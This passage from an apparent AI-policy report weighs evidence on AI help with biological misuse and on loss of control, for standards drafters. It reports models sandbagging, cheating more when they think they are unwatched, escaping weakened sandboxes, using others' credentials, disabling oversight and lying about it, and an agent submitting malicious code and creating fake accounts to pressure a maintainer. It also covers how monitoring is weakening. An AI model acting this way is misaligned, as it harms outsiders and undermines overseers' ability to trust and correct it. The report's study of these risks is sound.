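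In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agrees with the November decision but doubts that such tests would catch a step change in advance. One reason to share his doubt is that a test measures only the ability a model displays. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), Mowshowitz notes that scores on some of OpenAI's biology tests slipped slightly, and he worries about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. OpenAI had found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognizing when it was being tested. This evidence doesn't prove that the model was sandbagging, but it makes a low score less reassuring than it would be for an ordinary product.

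OpenAI's "High" threshold is the point at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI first treated a product as High in July 2025, in its *ChatGPT agent System Card*. It later treated GPT-5 as High as a precaution, saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could give such help. It also treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High, according to their system card.

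OpenAI's wording for GPT-6.2 is firmer. It "determined" that the models "meet" the High threshold, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate tests for a higher level, called Critical. Google reached a similar position in August 2025, when its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model set off an early warning for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. Google sets that warning below the level it considers dangerous.

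These decisions are good evidence of what competent developers now do. Three of the largest developers have, at least once, acted on a biological warning threshold without waiting for proof of harm, and some of the resulting filters get in the way of legitimate biologists who pay for the service. The decisions are not separate proofs that AI can help a novice cause an outbreak, because at least one was openly precautionary and the companies rely on many of the same kinds of test.

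OpenAI's higher-level tests leave much unsettled. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's account of a simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to plan and run several weeks of laboratory work on harmless organisms. OpenAI says it has no "indicative threshold" yet for what result would be a concern. In another exercise, two leading pandemic scientists asked a version without safeguards simple, open-ended questions to try to get ideas for new biological threats. They found it weak at this, which is evidence against the fear of novel weapons for now, at least when the attacker does not know what to ask.

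### How far methods differ

Uplift studies lack the kind of widely shared method that a standards committee would like to copy, as four from 2026 show.

| Study | Who took part | Compared with | Task | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | People with at most two weeks' relevant laboratory experience | The internet, with AI blocked | Laboratory work | Finishing three core tasks |
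| Zhang and colleagues | Novices | The internet | Biology on a computer | Accuracy |
| Gupta and colleagues, biological part | People with at least one relevant college course but no completed degree in the field | A search engine | A written attack plan | Specialists' ratings |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Novices | Another AI model | A written plan | Specialists' checklist of 14 points |

Nemesys Insights worked on the last two but used a different comparison in each, because Amazon wanted to know what its model added to public tools, while Reflection wanted to know what Beam would add when Kimi K3 was already available. Gupta and colleagues also cite a review of companies' model reports in which no report met a common set of criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests.

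Safeguards are also hard to compare. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, published in June 2026, finds no agreed way to judge whether they work, how they compare across models or how much stronger they should become as models improve. In SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, an early version with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off refused only 2.1% of requests for help in evading DNA screening, where earlier models had refused all of them. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request, as versions with the full production safeguards had done throughout. A single refusal rate for GPT-6.2 Astra could therefore have been 2% or 100%, depending on the version and its settings.

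GovAI's answer is to standardise what developers report. Its June paper recommends that they:

- publish results on shared tests, broken down by type of biological risk
- say how often safeguards wrongly block harmless questions
- report how easily people can get round the safeguards, and what the model can do once they have
- assess each major version on offer separately, since the same model may come with different safeguards
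- explain how protections will tighten as uplift grows

It also sketches "safeguard levels", which would combine such results into one judgement of whether a product is adequately protected against a given kind of attacker. GovAI presents these as preliminary.

Developers increasingly give vetted researchers a version of their models with fewer restrictions, but GovAI's October report on the EU's AI Act finds that most evaluations have covered the ordinary public version. GovAI wants developers to assess the trusted version too, and to set up a process for monitoring biological risks and reporting incidents after release. Without such a process, regulators learn little about how a company responds when it finds a problem.

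*Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the developers' association Frontier Model Forum, proposes levels of detail for reporting biological tests. NTI and Concordia AI have set up a working group on evaluation practice with experts from China, the EU, the UK and the US. This group may be the most useful to SC 42, where each country has one vote, because a format that Chinese and American evaluators had both helped to write would be easier to pass. The common ground so far is on reporting, and nobody has proposed a single uplift test that everyone should run.

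### Enough for a category, too little for a threshold

The evidence comfortably supports the second strength of naming, an entry in a list. A committee can ask people to consider a risk without knowing its size. The null result in the laboratory is a weak reason to leave out biological misuse, because it concerned beginners using models that developers have since replaced several times. Models now score higher than experts on the knowledge tests, and at least one company has banned people for what it regards as biological misuse.

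The evidence also supports the third strength, a category with its own analysis and controls, provided the text sets out questions and leaves the choice of test open. Anyone who reports an uplift result should state who took part, what the comparison was, whether the work was done on paper or at a bench, and which model version and safeguards they tested. The small firm with the chat assistant could put the same questions to its supplier without employing a biologist. The category should include trained users as well as novices, and help with failed experiments as well as information. It should also include an instruction to repeat the assessment when an organisation changes models, because a finding from mid-2025 may already be out of date.

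A numerical threshold, the fourth strength, would go beyond what anyone can measure. Suppose the standard barred a model from raising a novice's chance of success by more than half. The main result of the Massachusetts trial, which cost $1.9 million according to METR, is compatible with effects well below that limit and far above it. If 6.6% of novices succeed unaided, a trial would need roughly 1,100 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size. That is about fourteen times as many people as took part in the Massachusetts trial, and the models tested might be obsolete by the time the results appeared. If the committee wanted something firmer than questions, Panjabi's approach would suit the evidence better, because an organisation can agree in advance what it will do if a novice solves an expert's problem with AI, without first measuring uplift.

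## How strong the evidence of loss of control is, and whether it can be defined

Loss of control is harder to define than biological misuse. Some official definitions would cover an AI agent that briefly ignores its limits, while others cover only an irreversible disaster. The evidence for the first is much stronger than for the second, so a committee needs a definition before it can judge the evidence.

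### Rival definitions

Besides the European, Californian and ISO wording, two scientific definitions of loss of control matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the research by Bengio and colleagues, defines it as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires only that there is "no clear path to regaining control".

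| Text | Key wording | Sudden or gradual | One system or many | Role of intent | Can people regain control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | People can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | Not stated | One model | None needed | Possibly; a brief loss could count |
| California's SB 53 | A model "evading the control" of its developer or user | A single incident | One model | "Evading" suggests a purpose, but the statute does not require one | Not stated; the size of the harm decides |
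| ISO outline, 2024 | "Uncontrollable model autonomy" | Not stated | One model | None needed | "Uncontrollable" suggests not |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Outside anyone's control | Any speed, but the chapter leaves out gradual over-reliance | One or many | None needed | Only at extreme cost, or not at all |
| Singapore Consensus | Outside human control | Either | One or many | Accidental or intentional | No clear way |

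Bengio and colleagues call over-reliance on AI "passive" loss of control and mostly leave it aside, whereas the Singapore wording includes it. Suppose a city's officials have let AI write the budget for ten years, and nobody left on the staff can check it or write one without AI. Under the Singapore wording, the city may have lost control even though no system ever disobeyed an instruction.

None of the definitions requires a system to want anything. Bengio and colleagues define even deception by a system's observable outputs and their effects, without assuming anything about consciousness. This is convenient for a standard because auditors can check a system's logs without having to judge its motives, which they can't inspect.

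Definitions of loss of control differ most on whether control can be recovered. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a framework for responding to such emergencies, adopts the definition by Bengio and colleagues because that definition limits the term to catastrophic cases. This makes sense for an emergency planner, but a company needs a term that applies earlier, while somebody can still switch the system off.

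*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that work on loss of control often doesn't explain what control is. It also argues that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. If faulty AI agents scrambled a hospital's records, the staff would lose control of the hospital, but the agents wouldn't gain it.

### An agent that uses someone else's password

Whether an incident counts as loss of control depends heavily on how the term is defined. In an invented example, a wholesaler uses an AI agent to match invoices with payments. The agent has no access to one supplier's records, but it finds an administrator's password in an old shared document, uses it to open the records and finishes the job. The office manager notices the login the next morning and changes the password.

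- **EU Code of Practice:** arguably met. The manager could still shut the agent down, but could not *reliably* direct it.
- **SB 53:** not met. The agent evaded its user's control, but the possible harm was far below the statute's minimum.
- **ISO outline:** unclear. This looks like the kind of autonomy the drafters had in mind, but the manager brought it under control in a morning.
- ***International AI Safety Report 2026*:** not met. Regaining control took one new password.
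- **Singapore Consensus:** not met, for the same reason.

Suppose the agent had also changed the manager's access rights, and the firm needed outside specialists and three weeks to get back into its system. The European definition would clearly apply and the ISO wording probably would too, but SB 53 still would not. Whether the definition by Bengio and colleagues applied would depend on whether three weeks of lost business is "extremely costly". They do not specify for whom, and the loss could ruin the wholesaler while having little effect on society.

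The definitions differ mainly in how severe an event must be before the term applies, so a standard could define three grades. An *unauthorised action* would go beyond the system's permissions, whether or not anyone has tried to stop it. A *temporary loss of control* would begin when people with the authority to stop or correct the system try to do so and fail. A *lasting loss of control* would be one that they cannot reverse, or can reverse only at extreme cost. The password incident is an unauthorised action, and the three-week version is a temporary loss of control. A company could record both without deciding whether either was a catastrophe.

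The grades do not cover the city that can no longer write its own budget, because nobody there has tried to stop anything. A committee that wanted to include over-reliance would need a separate entry with different measures.

### Tests in a weakened sandbox

The best recent figures come from a test that closely resembles the password incident. Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep a model away from everything outside it. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Kovacs (2026) also reports the improvement in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*.

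The difference between Mythos 5 and the newer models is large, which suggests that developers can reduce this behaviour substantially. The difference between 3.1% and 3.3% is too small to mean much. A rate of 3% is not negligible for an agent in constant use. If the wholesaler's agent met 200 comparable opportunities a year, it would act on about six of them. Ordinary work probably offers fewer such opportunities than a deliberately weakened sandbox, but nobody knows how many fewer.

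Anthropic rated the overall risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour by Mythos 5.2 as low. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees, but complains that Anthropic's decisions on whether a slightly better model has crossed a risk threshold are ultimately "a function of vibes". Outside scrutiny of these ratings has been limited. Writing for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's August assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, although it made no redactions.

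### When the model suspects a test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 and found that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as people intend (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The model may not have believed it was being tested, since a cautious model might raise the possibility routinely, but testers still have very few runs that show how it behaves without that suspicion.

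If the 96% also applied to Anthropic's sandbox, which was a different test, the model would suspect a test in 960 of 1,000 runs. If it went outside the sandbox in 21 of those runs and in 10 of the other 40, the overall rate would be 3.1%, as Anthropic reported, but the rate without suspicion would be 25%. The overall rate would also be 3.1% if the model went outside the sandbox equally often with and without suspicion, so the rate without suspicion can't be worked out from the overall rate alone.

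There is some evidence that models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a researcher writing as peralice ran a test that tempts models to cheat, with and without an added line stating that the benchmark "measures agent behaviour". According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards on Fable.

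| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The result comes from one test environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. If it holds up, a company that tested Fable 5.2 with the line would have underestimated the cheating without the line by a factor of about five.

For Anthropic's own measure, reviewers examine a model's internal activity for signs that the model treats a situation as a test and lets this shape a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 showed such signs in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The 43% is compatible with AISI's 96%, because a model can consider that it is in a test without acting on the thought. cheema mainly criticises Anthropic for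 offering little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changes behaviour.

A company that distrusts tests can instead monitor the model at work, often by having another model review its actions and written reasoning. Monitoring is also getting harder. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) used AISI's tests of new models to track the properties that make monitoring possible. They found that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

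### Incidents that reached real people

In July 2026, UK AISI gave Mythos 5 a common type of cybersecurity exercise, retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model ran without its usual cyber safeguards and had internet access, which AISI allowed on purpose. In nine of 43 runs, it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations outside the test, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. AISI found no real-world harm but called the incident serious.

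Anthropic has disclosed four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. This is only partly reassuring, because an earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four cases, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts flagged as suspicious in the larger search.

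In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), UK AISI calls its own incident one of several across the sector. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and introduced real-time monitoring before resuming most of its work. Without such monitoring, testers may not learn of an unauthorised action until it is over.

On the three-grade scale, all five cases are unauthorised actions. They would count as temporary losses of control only if the testers had tried to stop the models and failed. They all happened during tests, so they are weak evidence of how often agents exceed their permissions in products that customers use. Anthropic's search does not fill this gap, because it concentrated on testing and training records.

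California may soon have better records of AI incidents. *California SB 53* (2025) requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. From 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised summary each year. But the statute counts "loss of control" as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring, but only if this demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. The AISI case would probably fall outside both categories, because nobody was hurt and the model deceived a software maintainer rather than its developer. A standard that asked companies to record unauthorised actions would therefore collect warnings that California's reports will mostly miss.

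### What contrived tests can show

A sceptic can object that testers build situations that invite bad behaviour. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and the models disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. Many employees would also break a rule if their manager gave them that instruction. The same objection applies to the cyber exercises, because the testers asked for an attack and removed the safeguards. On this view, the tests show what a model can do under pressure but say very little about its propensity, meaning how readily it would do such things in ordinary work.

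The best reply comes from AISI's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which reran the July exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when researchers asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less pronounced results in other companies' models. They advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

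This is a good answer to the claim that such behaviour means nothing outside a test. In its reasoning in July, the model treated real people as simulated, and it could make the same mistake in an office. AISI had also designed the exercise to measure hacking skill, not to provoke misconduct towards outsiders. But this answer does not show how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary work, and the sceptic is right that nobody knows.

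Models that suspect a test also seem to behave better in some cases and worse in others. Fable 5.2 cheated less when the instructions mentioned a behavioural test, while Mythos 5 justified attacks on the ground that nobody was real. Testers therefore cannot correct for suspicion by adding a few percentage points to every result. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise the test. The answer matters to a company choosing between models, because only better training would protect it in daily use.

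### What experts expect

No incident so far comes close to a lasting loss of control, so estimates of that risk rest on judgement. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #81* (2026), reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10%, though he judged current models low-risk. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts find outcomes as extreme as extinction plausible, while others find them implausible because they think either that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Narayanan and Kapoor, the Princeton sceptics, would not base policy on any such probability estimate.

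Hubinger's two judgements are consistent because one is about today's models and the other is about future models. A standard has to consider both because, if SC 42 publishes its guidance in 2027 and reviews it after five years, companies will be applying the 2027 text to the models of 2032.

Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. Agents still failed at long tasks and could not reliably complete key steps in copying themselves. Those findings are quickly becoming outdated, because the review also reported that the length of task an agent can handle had doubled about every seven months. At that pace, agents would handle tasks roughly 2.7 times as long by December as in February.

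Sudden takeover scenarios usually depend on AI that rapidly improves itself. METR (2026) evaluated Mythos 5.2 and thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. METR has also estimated that AI is speeding up such research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz, who cites the estimate, disputes Anthropic's judgment that the model had not reached one of the company's autonomy thresholds.

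A company cannot put a figure like Hubinger's in its risk register, because the figure is an estimate of extinction risk for the whole world, not of the risk that one firm will lose control of its agent. People could lose control of a system and survive. Well-informed people disagree about whether the risk is close to zero or above one in ten. That disagreement is a reason to ask companies to consider the risk, but they cannot use it to calculate their own.

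### From a catastrophe to a pathway

Risk analysts need something more concrete than "AI takes over". Chin tries to provide it in two steps. The first describes each catastrophic risk along seven dimensions:

- intent: whether anyone means to cause the harm
- competency: whether the AI succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful
- entity: whether people, AI or both cause it
- polarity: whether one agent is involved or many
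- linearity: whether the causes form a simple chain or feed back on one another
- reach: whether the harm spreads to outsiders
- order: whether the harm is direct or a consequence of some earlier effect

Each answer points to general measures. If many agents are involved, for instance, Chin suggests mapping how they interact.

The second step traces a pathway from a hazard, through an event, to a consequence, and looks for places to interrupt it. Chin's pathway for gradual loss of control runs as follows:

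1. The hazard is AI that can do many kinds of work. Most people welcome this, so there is little support for preventing it.
2. Companies adopt the systems widely.
3. The event is that AI displaces human labour, and people can no longer find jobs that pay enough.
4. People cannot afford basic necessities.
5. The consequence is that they lose their autonomy.

Because the hazard is desirable, Chin places most of the measures later in the chain, where they manage how society adopts AI and ensure that people's needs are met. The pathway breaks a vague fear into claims that economists could test one by one. It also shows the problem of definition again. No one loses the ability to shut down a model at any step, so the European definition would not apply.

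The pathway for sudden loss of control is less useful. The hazard is a superintelligent AI, the event is the AI creating bioweapons and building drones, and the consequence is human extinction. Chin takes the scenario from a work of fiction and acknowledges that some readers will find it unrealistic. Chin does not assign probabilities to the pathways and warns that each shows only one of many possible scenarios. The dimensions are also open to interpretation. For gradual loss of control, Chin's text and summary table differ on two of the seven.

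The method works better on a smaller scale. Here it is applied to the wholesaler, with measures that the firm could take.

| Stage | At the wholesaler | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | An agent that can find and use passwords | Ask the developer how often the model exceeds its permissions in tests |
| Other risk sources | A password in a shared document; an agent trained to finish tasks | Remove stored passwords; tell the agent to stop and ask when it lacks access |
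| Event | The agent opens records it has no right to see | Enforce access limits outside the model; alert a person to unusual logins |
| Consequence | Leaked data, wrong payments or staff locked out | Keep a separate means of shutdown and a backup, and rehearse using them |

Bengio and colleagues name three features of an agent's surroundings that the firm could use to judge the severity: how critical the connected systems are, what the agent can reach, and what it has permission to do. An agent that can only read invoices needs much less attention than one that can also make payments.

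*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies a related engineering method to a frontier developer to identify how control could fail at each point between the person in charge and the system. In the wholesaler's case, the manager might make the wrong decision from an accurate log, or rely on a log that is late or incorrect. An order to stop might never reach the agent, or might have no effect when it does. A shutdown drill could usefully test for these failures. But the study defines unacceptable losses from the viewpoint of the developer and its executives, including losses of reputation and revenue. A general standard would have to add harm to everyone else.

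### A definition, a category and no threshold

The evidence fairly easily supports the second strength of naming, an entry in a list, because agents have already exceeded their limits in ways that affected people. The committee could keep the line on "uncontrollable model autonomy" in the 2024 ISO outline, but it should add a definition, for which the three grades would be a starting point.

The third strength, a category with its own analysis and controls, is also justified if the category focuses on unauthorised actions and temporary loss of control. There is direct evidence of unauthorised actions, and the measures against both are ordinary enough for a small firm to understand. The evidence for lasting loss of control is mostly expert judgement about future systems. The standard could name lasting loss as a possible consequence, to explain why the smaller incidents matter, and leave the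 specialised testing to developers.

A numerical threshold would not work yet. Suppose a standard allowed a company to release an agent only if it exceeded its permissions in fewer than 1% of test situations. About 300 runs without a breach would support that claim with 95% confidence. But if the agent suspected a test in 96% of runs, the company would need about 7,500 runs to get 300 in which it did not, and someone would have to decide which runs those were. A requirement to rehearse a shutdown would be easier to check.
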